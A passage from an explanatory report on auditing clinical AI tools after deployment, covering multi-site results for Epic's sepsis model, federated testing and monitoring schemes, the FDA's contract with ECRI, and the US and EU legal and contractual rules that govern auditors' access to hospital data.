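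At each site, the researchers picked the score that would catch 60 per cent of the cases, then measured what else happened at that threshold:

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
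| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed about as well as Epic had reported, or better, and it beat the old version at every site. The comparison was fair because the old version kept running silently on the same patients after the new one took over the alerts. The old version's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

Most alerts would still have been false. At Michigan, only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. The burden looks heavier when counted by individual scores, which the model recalculates every 15 minutes. Depending on the site, staff would have had to respond to 24 to 69 high scores to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours after the first, as Wong and colleagues recommend.

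In the second row of the table, a score of 30 is well above the 60 per cent threshold at Michigan and below it at Emory. Each site had adjusted the model to its own patients, so the four were in a sense using different models under one version number. If an auditor sent every site the same query, the coordinating centre couldn't simply add up the patients with scores over 30. An output log for this product would also need to record which local adjustment was in use.

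The last row concerns patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before the hospital had a blood count for them. Epic advises ignoring the model's scores in that situation because they are unstable, so the researchers left these patients out. That is reasonable if the question is how well the model works when hospitals use it as instructed. But a patient might want to know how often the alert catches sepsis at all. If the excluded cases count as missed, the 60 per cent falls to about 42 per cent at Michigan and 54 per cent at Emory. (Some of these people were probably so obviously ill that nobody needed an alert.)

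In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### How much of the difference is the model?

The model has better results in the table for Cleveland than for Ann Arbor, but some of that difference may come from differences between the patients.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in Massachusetts. For five and a half months in 2024, the model scored every adult patient without showing doctors the results. In 68 per cent of the 198,494 visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. The AUROC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Most patients who go home the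 same day are easy to score as low risk, so a hospital that includes many of them will get a higher AUROC even if its model is no better at distinguishing between seriously ill patients.

The four-site results fit this explanation. The median visit lasted about five hours or less at Emory and MetroHealth, about 22 hours at Michigan and 30 hours at OHSU. Michigan and OHSU also had the lower AUROCs. An auditor comparing hospitals should therefore ask for separate counts for admitted patients and for those who went straight home.

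The result also depends on what counts as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three official definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

If the pass mark were an AUROC of 0.90, the model would pass under one definition and fail under the other two. Someone could therefore get the preferred answer by choosing the definition, without falsifying anything. The ranking of the definitions also depends on the measure. The model did best with Sepsis-3 on a measure that gives more weight to false alarms, partly because that definition produces more cases. The hospitals had also trained their copy of the model on Sepsis-3.

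An alert is of little use if it arrives after the doctor has started looking for sepsis. Wong and colleagues allowed for this by moving the time of each case back to the doctor's first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. When Dutta and colleagues discarded all scores from after the first lactate order, their AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but using blood cultures or antibiotics as the cutoff instead made no difference. The teams used different methods on different patients, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

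Live alerts can also lead doctors to record more cases, as may have happened with BEACON in Bern, because Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates after the new version went live. This is only partly reassuring, because the old version had already been sounding alerts at the same sites. Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by keeping the scores hidden.

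Both teams had planned the breakdowns that revealed variation in their results. But Dutta and colleagues published results by type of hospital, not for each of the nine. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.88 at the academic centres, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the two small critical access hospitals. Because the 0.90 covers five community hospitals, performance could have been poor at one of them without being visible in the published results.

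Their tables also include groups that most networks would suppress as too small. Under the surveillance definition, one patient admitted through obstetrics had sepsis, and the AUROC for that group was 0.04. PCORnet would have masked the count, but this wouldn't have hindered an audit, because one patient is too few to show whether a model works.

### Sending the model to the data

Epic's customers could test the model because it was already running in their hospitals. MedPerf, an open-source platform from the engineering consortium MLCommons, lets hospitals test models they have never used. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*. A test works roughly as follows:

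1. A committee defines the task and the measure of success, and supplies a program that puts each site's data into the same format.
2. Each hospital prepares its data and registers a digital fingerprint of them, which would reveal any later change.
3. Developers package their models so that they run the same way on any suitable computer.
4. The hospital downloads a model, runs it locally and compares its answers with those of experts.
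5. The hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to upload them.

The central server coordinates this without holding any patient data. As in PCORnet, a hospital can see its result before releasing it, so it can withhold a result it dislikes.

The largest demonstration was a 2022 contest for models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. It tested 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents. The usual score for this task measures how much a model's outline overlaps with an expert's. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) found that the models transferred well to new institutions on average but failed badly on some of the data.

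The contest tested research models on scans that experts had already marked up, so its results are weak evidence of how products perform in daily use. But it showed that dozens of institutions in different countries can run the same models and return comparable scores.

Much of the work on federated methods in medicine has gone into training models rather than testing them. In federated training, each hospital improves a copy of a model on its own patients' data and sends the changes to a central computer, which averages them and returns an updated model. This cycle repeats many times, and the final model still has to be tested. Hospitals need powerful computers and must follow a shared schedule, and the changes they send can leak information about patients.

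Testing usually takes one run per model. It needs less computing power than training, a slow hospital can finish a week late, and each hospital shares only a few numbers. It is also useful to hospitals that buy their AI and don't want to build it. These are strong reasons for an auditor to start with testing. But testing saves less work when experts have to label cases by hand, because training needs those labels too. Testing also only finds the fault, so someone still has to repair the model or stop using it.

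### Three monitoring schemes

A one-off test soon goes out of date, so several groups are building systems for continuous monitoring. They differ in what hospitals share:

| Scheme | What hospitals share | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| VAMOS, Vanderbilt | Lessons and standards; comparison of live results is a later aim | The hospital's own teams |
| FAMOS, Leeds | Performance figures, while patient data stay on site | Clinicians, through a dashboard |
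| Coalition for Health AI registry | Results on agreed measures | The public, under the 2025 plan |

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville developed the Vigilant AI Monitoring Operations System, or VAMOS. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* describes a dashboard that tracks a model's accuracy, drift and fairness, and how staff respond to its alerts. The hospital sets limits for each measure, and staff can investigate, update or pause a model that crosses one. Vanderbilt has demonstrated a version that monitors a model for predicting which patients will return to hospital.

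Vanderbilt has made the software open source and started a collaborative whose listed members include OHSU, Mass General Brigham and the University of California, San Francisco. Peter Embi, who leads the project, gives the example of a hospital with many Hispanic patients that finds a fault in a model and warns other users before they notice it. The network can't do this automatically yet. Epic's sepsis model would be an obvious first candidate, since OHSU and Mass General Brigham have already evaluated its second version.

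VAMOS mainly helps hospitals check themselves. An outside auditor would still need permission to see the dashboard, but a hospital that already calculates these figures every day could answer an auditor's query with little extra work.

The Federated AI Monitoring Service, or FAMOS, is a pilot at Leeds Teaching Hospitals, part of Britain's National Health Service. The company Newton's Tree built it to monitor other companies' products, including imaging software from Annalise.ai and Qure.ai. FAMOS shows its figures within 20 seconds of the AI's output. Radiologists also regularly review cases and compare their readings with the AI's.

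Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* reports that clinicians at one pilot site were more inclined to accept the AI's answers without enough scrutiny, and that there were patterns of flaws in the images. The first finding is especially relevant to auditors because two hospitals with equally accurate software could harm different numbers of patients if only one catches the software's mistakes. But the chief executive of Newton's Tree wrote the account, and it contains no accuracy figures for any product or site, so outsiders can't judge how well the AI or the monitoring worked.

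The Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, has proposed the most public of the three schemes. In 2025 it planned a national registry where health systems could report how a product performs on their own patients, all using the same measures. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* lists 11 founding health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, the Cleveland Clinic and Stanford Medicine. They were still choosing the measures then, and the coalition was deciding how to add the results.

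The registry centers on model cards, in which developers describe a model's training data, intended use and fairness. A developer that fills in its card correctly in effect gets the coalition's approval, which buyers could easily mistake for evidence that the product works. Results from each hospital would be much more informative, if hospitals also reported the bad ones. The coalition relies on hospitals to do their own calculations, so the registry would need some of the checks on honesty that any federated audit needs. The coalition plans to offer monitoring help to hospitals with fewer resources.

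### The FDA hires ECRI

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how it should measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to MedTech Dive, it received more than 100 replies, and respondents disagreed about who should do the work. Patients wanted stronger reporting after a product goes on sale, and medical groups thought manufacturers should be responsible for it. Manufacturers wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, industry groups pointed to the quality management systems that device makers must already have, and opposed a new framework for AI.

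Each group was inclined to leave the main burden with someone else, but neither manufacturers nor hospitals can do the job alone. A manufacturer knows its software but usually doesn't learn what happened to the patients, while a hospital has the patients' records but may not know what changed in the last update.

The FDA next contracted a third party to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI (2026), a non-profit that works on health care safety, announced on December 3, 2026 that it had won the contract. The contract comes from the agency's device centre and is separate from Sentinel, the FDA's network for drugs.

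Yesil (2026) describes the plan in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*. Hospitals will join a Clinical AI Advisory Group, and ECRI will analyse 12 months of data on devices in use and publish evaluation reports and interactive dashboards. 康 (2026) reports in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* that ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory. That would be useful because a device that works in the laboratory but fails in a hospital probably has a problem with the local data, patients or staff.

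Neither Yesil nor 康 specifies whether hospitals will send ECRI individual records or only totals. Individual records would make odd results easier to follow up, but more hospitals might join if they only had to send totals. It is also unclear which of the more than 1,600 FDA-authorised devices ECRI will choose, or whether hospitals will have to supply output logs.

The project will recruit hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months of data start only after that, they won't be complete until spring 2028. The project could start earlier with hospitals that can supply data from the past year, but many hospitals may not have kept the software's outputs. Yesil describes the project as real-time monitoring, which seems optimistic for its first phase. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, was more cautious at a conference in November. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with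 the FDA* (2026) reports that he spoke of developing a framework for evaluating devices, and gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals.

Schabacker also questioned how much protection patients get from a rule requiring a doctor to check the AI's reading of an X-ray. A hospital with such a rule still needs to find out how often doctors catch serious mistakes, and to decide in advance who may switch the system off. ECRI's monitoring could supply some of the evidence on how often doctors catch mistakes, if the data include what they did after seeing the AI's reading.

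Separately, ECRI collects voluntary reports of errors involving AI, investigates them and shares its findings with the people who submitted them. These reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure but, like the reports the FDA collects, can't be used to calculate a rate of harm. The new contract could provide the totals needed to calculate that rate for the hospitals that take part.

Those hospitals will be volunteers, as in every other case here. The two 2026 studies of Epic's second version covered 18 hospitals in total, while 731 were using it in 2025. Most of the 18 belong to large systems with their own researchers, and a small hospital that installed the model and never checked it is unlikely to appear in such a study. The ECRI project will have the same bias unless it deliberately recruits such hospitals and pays for the staff time they need.

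It will also have to decide how much to publish. Wong and colleagues named both the product and the four health systems, so a hospital considering the sepsis model can look for the site most like itself. This much disclosure remains unusual. If ECRI's dashboards combine all the hospitals, or group devices by type without naming them, the FDA may learn which products need attention, but a hospital choosing between two products will not.

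## Which data-access rules stop an outside auditor?

Nearly all the hospitals in these tests either examined software they already used or volunteered to take part. An outsider who wants to test a model at any other hospital has to deal with American privacy law, research rules, and the contracts of the network and the software's vendor. Many of the legal problems disappear if records stay in the hospital and only totals leave, but most of the contractual problems remain.

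### What HIPAA lets a hospital send

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects health records that identify a patient. It binds hospitals, insurers and the contractors who handle records for them. They can use these records for treatment, payment and running their own organisations, but most other uses require the patient's written authorisation unless one of the law's exceptions applies. States can set stricter rules.

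These limits do not apply to information that identifies nobody. eCFR's *§ 164.514 Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, gives hospitals two ways to meet that standard. A statistical expert can determine and document that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Alternatively, the hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, most geographic details below the state level, and every part of a date except the year. In that case, the hospital must also know of no way to identify a patient from what is left.

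Losing the dates would ruin most audits based on individual records. If a patient got drug X on March 3 and bled on March 24, an auditor would see only that both events happened in 2026. Federated queries suit HIPAA well because the hospital can compare the dates before removing them and report only, for example, that 60 low-risk patients bled within 90 days.

The hospital's staff also need permission to calculate that figure from the records. According to eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions*, creating de-identified information is one of a hospital's "health care operations", which don't require each patient's authorisation. A hospital can therefore calculate totals that identify nobody and give them to a regulator, a university or a newspaper. Under HIPAA, an independent auditor may receive these totals, but the hospital doesn't have to provide them.

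HIPAA sets no minimum count. The cut-offs of 11 and 20 come from agency and network policies, so an auditor could negotiate a lower cut-off if an expert agreed that the risk of re-identification was very small.

A hospital can keep full dates in a limited data set, but the recipient must promise not to identify or contact the patients. HIPAA allows hospitals to share these data sets only for research, public health or health care operations, so an auditor working for any other purpose can't get one.

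### Who may see individual records

Totals aren't enough for an auditor who needs to read charts or find out why a model failed. eCFR's *§ 164.512 Uses and disclosures* lists the situations in which a hospital may share identifiable records without asking patients:

| Who is auditing | Possible route | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A public health authority, such as the FDA | Public health | The law must authorise it to collect the information for that purpose |
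| An agency that oversees health care | Health oversight | The law must authorise the audit |
| A contractor for either agency | The agency's own route | The work must fall within the contract or grant of authority |
| The maker of an FDA-regulated product | Product safety and effectiveness | Only products for which the maker is responsible |
| An auditor whom the hospital hires | Health care operations | The auditor works for the hospital |
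| An independent researcher | Research | Usually needs patients' authorisation, a waiver or a limited data set |
| Anyone else | None of these | De-identified data or patients' authorisation |

A regulator has the strongest case for access. The oversight exception expressly covers audits and inspections, including checks on compliance with a regulatory programme or civil rights law. An agency that enforces civil rights law could use it to investigate whether the bleeding-risk software failed more often for women. The hospital may also rely, where reasonable, on a public official's statement that the request covers no more information than necessary.

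A contractor can prove to the hospital that it acts for an agency by showing its contract or a letter on government letterhead. ECRI, which the FDA has hired to monitor AI devices, could probably use the public health exception if its contract gives it that role. A private auditor can't declare itself an overseer. The health department defined the term narrowly partly to stop private bodies from using it to justify any request they liked.

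The makers' exception covers monitoring after a product goes on sale. If the FDA regulates the bleeding-risk software, its developer could ask hospitals for the records of patients who bled, though not for records about a competitor's software. An auditor working for the developer might also be able to use the exception, but the developer would then be paying for the audit of its own software and controlling access to the evidence.

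Hospitals can also hire an auditor. Health care operations include quality assessment and auditing, and a contractor that works for several hospitals may combine their identifiable records for analyses related to those operations. Fifty hospitals could therefore hire one firm to investigate the same sepsis alert. The contracts would determine whether the firm could publish its findings, so a firm that wanted to be independent would have to settle that before starting.

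An independent researcher can ask an IRB or a privacy board to waive patients' authorisation. A privacy board must include at least one person with no connection to the hospital or the study's sponsor. Researchers may also look at records to prepare a study, as long as they take no identifiable information away. The rules are simpler for research on patients who have died, but an auditor who saw only the sepsis patients who died couldn't calculate how many cases the alert missed.

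Under each of these exceptions, the hospital "may" share records but doesn't have to. It could therefore refuse a regulator's legally valid request unless another law or a contract required it to comply.

### Research, surveillance or quality improvement

The Common Rule is the set of federal regulations on research involving people. It covers research that federal agencies carry out or fund, and many universities and hospitals follow it for other studies too. Like HIPAA, it defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Whether an audit counts as research therefore depends more on its purpose than on the calculations it involves.

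A hospital that counts missed sepsis cases to decide whether to keep an alert is doing quality improvement. Several hospitals might compare their results for the same reason. But if their main aim is to find out whether the alert works in American hospitals generally, they are probably doing research. Publishing the results doesn't by itself make the work research. IRBs may disagree about where quality improvement ends and research begins.

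The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) lists public health surveillance among the activities that don't count as research. The FDA, as a public health authority, uses this exclusion for Sentinel. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) defines "public health authority" to include an agency's contractors and also foreign governments, which HIPAA's definition leaves out. A foreign regulator could therefore be exempt from the research rules but still need an American authority's direction before a hospital could send it identifiable records under HIPAA's public health exception.

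SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research participants, warns that not everything a public health authority does is surveillance. An audit that an agency commissions mainly to improve its statistical methods would probably still be research.

The Common Rule also excludes journalism that focuses on particular people. A reporter investigating one patient's missed bleed therefore doesn't need IRB approval. But HIPAA has no matching exception, so the hospital can't give the reporter the chart unless the patient authorises it.

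If an audit is research, an IRB usually has to review it unless one of the rule's exemptions applies. One exemption covers some studies of existing health records that HIPAA already protects. SACHRP points out that much research of this kind poses minimal risk and may qualify for a waiver of consent. An IRB can grant one if:

- the risk to patients is minimal
- the researchers couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver
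- the researchers couldn't practicably use information that doesn't identify people
- the waiver won't harm patients' rights or welfare
- the researchers give patients relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

An audit of old sepsis cases could often meet these conditions. Some patients will have died or moved, and those who reply to a letter may differ from those who don't, as eMERGE's survey suggested. Trying to contact everyone could therefore make the audit more expensive and its results less accurate. But an IRB would be right to ask why totals weren't enough before approving central access to charts.

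Keeping records at the site makes this review easier and sometimes unnecessary, because an auditor who receives only totals doesn't obtain identifiable information. But hospital staff who read charts for a research audit do use identifiable information, so they may still need an exemption, approval or a waiver.

### What users promise the networks

Permission under HIPAA doesn't override a network's contract. PaTH, the PCORnet member network centred on Pennsylvania, restricts outside users to research, so an FDA inspector collecting evidence about a defective product would have to get the data another way or negotiate new terms.

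N3C publicly posts the abstracts of approved projects, including those from government agencies. Hospitals and patients can therefore see who is using the data, but an agency couldn't start a confidential investigation of a product in N3C.

The rule against identifying institutions is a more serious problem for audits. Suppose an auditor notices that an anonymous hospital's results got much worse in the week when a well-known hospital announced new software. Even trying to confirm that they are the same hospital could break N3C's draft code of conduct, although the hospital may need to be warned. Under the draft code, users who break the rules immediately lose access, and N3C may tell their employers.

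Hospitals have a reason to want this promise, since they contributed their records for research and might refuse to do so again if users could publish rankings. In the most urgent cases, the network's own staff, who know which hospital each code represents, could still pass the warning on to the hospital. That would help patients there without telling the public where the failure happened.

Even when the data stay at each site, as in a federated network, the coordinating centre may know which hospital sent each total but have promised not to tell the auditor. An audit programme that used PCORnet should therefore get the sites' agreement to be named before anyone sees the results.

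Software also cannot stop sites from opting out of an audit, which PCORnet allows and the new N3C will allow for some institutions. The auditor could at least publish how many eligible sites declined, because a finding from 12 volunteer sites means something different if 40 others refused.

The draft code also requires users to confirm that N3C's data sets contain no tribal affiliation, and to follow tribal laws and policies. An auditor couldn't use N3C to check whether a model worked for members of a particular tribe, even if that tribe had requested the audit. HIPAA is more flexible, because its definitions of public health authorities and oversight agencies include Indian tribes and their contractors. So a tribe could arrange an audit directly with the hospitals that treat its members, if the hospitals agreed and had recorded tribal affiliation.

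### NIH's controlled-access rules

Between 2024 and 2026, NIH tightened the rules for data that researchers need its approval to use. The changes affect N3C and the genetic data that eMERGE shares through NIH, but generally not a hospital's own records.

The new standards apply in full to repositories that meet four conditions. NIH (2025) covers those that:

- receive NIH support
- store or provide data for research
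- review requests before giving access
- rely on federal employees to authorise that access.

NIH introduced the requirements in stages, and the last took effect on February 25, 2026. They cover security, data submission, access procedures and public information about how the repository works.

The definition excludes cloud workspaces that store data temporarily and coordinating centres that manage data only for a particular programme. So a federated audit network could probably avoid these standards, even with NIH funding, as long as it didn't turn its results into a general repository of individual records.

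Access also depends on where the auditor works. Since April 4, 2025, NIH has banned institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories (*Implementation Update*, 2025). An auditor at an institution in Shanghai couldn't examine N3C's records, even to check a product used in both China and the United States.

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) also forbids approved users to enter controlled genomic data into public AI tools. They may train a generative model on the data if NIH approves, but they can share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and they must give it up when the project closes. These rules exist because a model can memorise parts of its training data and reveal them later.

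These limits matter most to an auditor working with the kind of data eMERGE holds. Suppose a commercial chatbot explains genetic risk to patients and an auditor wants to test it on eMERGE participants. The auditor couldn't paste the participants' results into the public version of the chatbot. If the auditor trained a generative model to judge the chatbot's answers, nobody outside the approved group could use that model to check the audit, and the auditor couldn't keep it after closing the project.

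In a separate request for comments, NIH called the limit on sharing and keeping models a temporary pause until it issued further guidance. The limit appears to still apply. The access terms in NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), which cover technical work rather than research, still forbid sharing data or anything derived from them without approval.

Those terms also describe an obstacle that could surprise a regulator. A Certificate of Confidentiality protects identifiable, sensitive information that researchers collected or compiled for a study. Its holder may not give that information to people outside the research, except:

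- when a law requires it
- for the patient's medical treatment
- with the patient's consent
- for other scientific research that follows federal rules.

HIPAA's public health exception allows a hospital to share records but doesn't require it to, so it wouldn't satisfy a certificate's requirement that the law compel disclosure. Even a legal requirement doesn't permit disclosure for use in a court case or similar proceeding.

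A regulator would therefore often do better to ask the hospital for its ordinary treatment records than to ask a research network for its copy. Totals that identify nobody would also avoid the problem.

In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed going further with a draft policy that would require controls on personal health data from all the human research it supports, even if the data never went to a repository. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes with entries up to November 2026, describes the draft as still under consideration, so the new requirements are not in force.

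The draft isn't intended to govern data that researchers share to meet a regulator's requirements. It also says NIH may give guidance on data that usually don't need controls, including summary results. Both points would help auditors, but the draft doesn't say how the rules would apply to a federated query. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) has asked NIH to address federated and enclave-based analysis explicitly.

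### The Justice Department's bulk data rule

The Justice Department has a separate rule to stop foreign adversaries from getting large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. It applies to the countries on NIH's list and to people and companies under their ownership, control or direction. According to the Justice Department's *Data Security*, the rule took effect on April 8, 2025, and its remaining audit and reporting duties followed that October. eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* still listed the rule in July 2026, and in August Thomson Reuters (2026) described its compliance requirements as fully in force.

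Healthcare Law Insights (2026) gives the thresholds as more than 10,000 people for health data and more than 100 for genomic data, counted over 12 months. A multi-hospital audit could easily exceed both. Removing names doesn't exempt the data, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.206 Bulk U.S. sensitive personal data* (2025) includes anonymised, de-identified and encrypted data.

The rule wouldn't normally affect an American auditor with no links to those countries, but it could affect an audit of software from a Chinese-owned developer. If the developer offered to rerun its model on 20,000 patients' scans, removing the names wouldn't be enough to let the hospital send them. The rule bans some transfers outright and allows others under employment, vendor or investment agreements, but only with safeguards designed to keep the foreign party away from the protected data.

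The hospital could instead run a sealed copy of the model on its own computers and return only totals. That would remove most of the risk, although the definition doesn't expressly exempt totals. The hospital would also have to keep the developer's engineers from seeing the scans when they logged in to repair the software.

Organisations that make these restricted agreements must also have an independent audit every year. Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026) say in *The Approaching Audit and Certification Deadlines Under the Bulk Data Transfer Rule* that the first should be complete by October 2026. These audits examine who can access the data but don't test whether a medical model works.

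Government audits may be exempt from much of this. Ropes & Gray's *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions* (2025) explains that an exemption for official government business covers much federally funded research, including work under NIH grants. An FDA contractor could probably rely on that exemption too. A privately funded auditor would have to check the backgrounds of its staff, owners and suppliers.

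### Contracts with the software's vendor

An AI vendor's license terms can forbid a hospital to let outsiders test the software or to publish the results. Some database companies have long used such bans, which lawyers call DeWitt clauses after a computer scientist whose tests embarrassed Oracle. Medical AI contracts are usually confidential, so it is hard to know how many contain similar bans.

The contract restricts the hospital itself, so keeping the data at the site doesn't remove this barrier. Auditing past outputs is less likely to break the contract than rerunning the model, which may need a new licence. But a confidentiality clause could cover the model's scores, its version history or the alert threshold.

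The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 limits gag clauses imposed by developers of federally certified health-record software. These developers may not restrict what customers communicate about matters such as the software's usability, its security and their experience of using it. The regulations give especially strong protection to reports of safety hazards that users send to government agencies. Developers can still protect their intellectual property and restrict some communication about parts of the software that users don't see.

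The ban probably makes it easier for hospitals to discuss an alert built into a certified record system. Researchers have already named Epic's sepsis model and published how many cases it missed. But the ban generally doesn't cover a company that sells only standalone scan-reading software and no certified record software. The law also protects what customers say, but it doesn't give an auditor the right to a working copy of the model.

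A hospital has the most power to change these terms before it buys. It could require the vendor to allow independent tests, supply version histories and accept publication of the results. A group of hospitals could also insist on these terms together. Hospitals with existing contracts may have to wait until renewal.

### Five agreements for Cumulus

Data-sharing agreements with hospitals can be much easier to reach when no individual records leave the hospital. *Cumulus* (McMurry, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2024) describes a federated system that five American health care organisations installed to share information with local health departments. The paper reports that a policy of releasing only totals "greatly facilitated data sharing agreements".

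At each site, Cumulus copies records into an area the site controls, using a standard export function that certified health-record software must support. It then extracts facts from doctors' notes, removes identifiers and counts patients. It deletes groups of fewer than 10 patients before the site uploads its table of counts. No central office can query the individual records directly.

McMurry and colleagues argue that a security breach involving only patient counts wouldn't be a HIPAA disclosure and wouldn't require the site to contact patients. This simplified the administrative and security reviews. The sites also didn't have to argue separately about whether the work was research. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) paid for the project through the CDC Foundation, which classified it as public health work outside the research rules. The review committee at Boston Children's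 Hospital agreed, and the project informed the lead investigators at every site of this decision.

After approval, the sites took 14 to 53 days to configure the software. McMurry and colleagues don't report how long the approvals took or compare them with approvals for a system that shares individual records. The evidence that a totals-only rule helps is therefore the experience of people who negotiated the agreements, not measured time savings.

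The installation was also at an early stage. One site had loaded records for only 222 patients, another had loaded none of its patients' visits, and two of the five sites had a live dashboard that health departments could use. Four of the sites were academic medical centres and the fifth was a health information exchange, which connects different providers' records. Small hospitals without technical staff might have found the same agreement harder to carry out.

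Releasing only totals does not guarantee privacy, because an attacker may be able to work out details about individuals by subtracting one total from another. Cumulus calculates counts for every combination of the chosen variables, which gives an attacker many totals to work with. Auditors could reduce this risk by requesting only the few combinations they need.

The five organisations were counting symptoms and diseases, which don't reveal whether a hospital chose bad software. An AI audit could reveal that, so a hospital's managers might refuse one even if its privacy office approved it on the same terms. Even so, Cumulus is good evidence that an auditor should ask for totals first and request patient charts only when a result needs explaining.

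### Law, contracts and fear of liability

An auditor who meets a refusal needs to know where it comes from, because a better privacy method can't change a contract:

| Barrier | Where it comes from | Effect of keeping records at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on sharing identifiable records | HIPAA and state law | Mostly removes it, if the totals identify nobody |
| Ethics review and consent for research | Common Rule and local policies | Makes it smaller, but chart reviews may still need approval |
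| Confidentiality of research records | Federal law on certificates | Removes it for totals that identify nobody |
| Transfers to countries of concern | Justice Department rule | Mostly removes it, if foreign staff can't see the records |
| Controls on repositories and AI models | NIH policies and user agreements | Avoids most of it, if the audit uses hospitals' own records |
| Research-only terms, secrecy about sites and opt-outs | Network agreements | None |
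| Bans on testing or publication | Vendor contracts, within legal limits | None |
| Refusals that no rule requires | Habit or fear of liability | May help with privacy worries, but not with fear of lawsuits |

Habit can stop an outside auditor as effectively as a legal ban. Hospital lawyers take a risk when they approve an unfamiliar audit, and they are rarely blamed for faults that go undiscovered because they refused one. The hospital may cite HIPAA when its real objection is that the request is new. The auditor can test this by asking for de-identified totals and offering a standard agreement that other hospitals have already signed. If the hospital still refuses, privacy law probably isn't the reason.

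Fear of lawsuits is harder to overcome, because an audit could help a patient sue. HIPAA allows hospitals to disclose records under a court order, so it wouldn't keep the evidence out of court.

A 2005 US federal law generally keeps a hospital's analysis of a safety problem confidential and out of lawsuits if the hospital sends it to a registered patient safety organisation. The law doesn't protect the original medical records, and probably wouldn't protect an output log that the hospital kept for ordinary use. An audit programme could use this protection to persuade cautious hospitals to take part, but the confidentiality would usually prevent it from naming the hospitals that had the failing model.

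## Which laws let a regulator or auditor in, and who should run the network?

American privacy law allows a hospital to answer an auditor but doesn't require it to. In the European Union, hospitals will have to supply data for approved purposes, including testing algorithms, from 2029. The FDA can demand a good deal from device makers but little from hospitals, so most American proposals for monitoring medical AI depend on persuading hospitals to join.

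### Europe's duty to supply data

The European Union adopted the European Health Data Space regulation in February 2025. It includes rules on "secondary use", which means using health data for something other than treating the patient. These rules apply from March 26, 2029 to most data, and from March 2031 to some other kinds, including genomic and clinical trial data.

Hospitals, insurers and other holders of health data must then supply the data that a health data access body requests for an approved project. Each member state must name at least one of these public bodies by March 2027. The duty covers health records, insurance claims and data that medical devices generate automatically. An AI system's scores would probably fall into one of these categories, but a hospital that never recorded them would have no scores to supply. The smallest businesses, which could include some doctors'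 practices, are exempt unless national law includes them.

The permitted purposes include scientific research that contributes to public health or the quality and safety of care. The regulation explicitly includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms" in such research, so a university or a private auditor can apply. Only public bodies can use the data for official tasks such as regulation and public health surveillance, but they can have a contractor do the work. A European regulator could hire an auditor, much as the FDA has hired ECRI, and the hospitals would have to supply the data.

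An auditor who needs only totals can submit a health data request and get anonymous statistics. One who needs individual records must apply for a data permit and work inside a secure processing environment. Like N3C's enclave, this environment logs users' activity and releases only results that identify nobody. A permit can last ten years and be extended once for up to ten more, so an auditor could follow a product for much longer than the three years N3C allows.

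The process could be slow. The regulation sets these time limits for individual records, with the longest extensions in brackets:

| Step | Ordinary applicant | Public health body on the fast track |
|---|---|---|
| Access body decides on the permit | 3 months (6) | 2 months (3) |
| Hospital supplies the data | 3 months (6) | 3 months (6) |
| Access body makes the data available | 2 months | 2 months |
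| Total | 8 months (14) | 7 months (11) |

The access body can also set a longer time for the last step. A request for totals should take no more than six months where possible, while a typical PCORnet count takes six to eight weeks. Price cites a study that found 43 per cent of recalls of AI devices in the United States came within a year of clearance. A European audit that started when such a product went on sale might finish after the recall. These are upper limits, though, and the access bodies may be faster.

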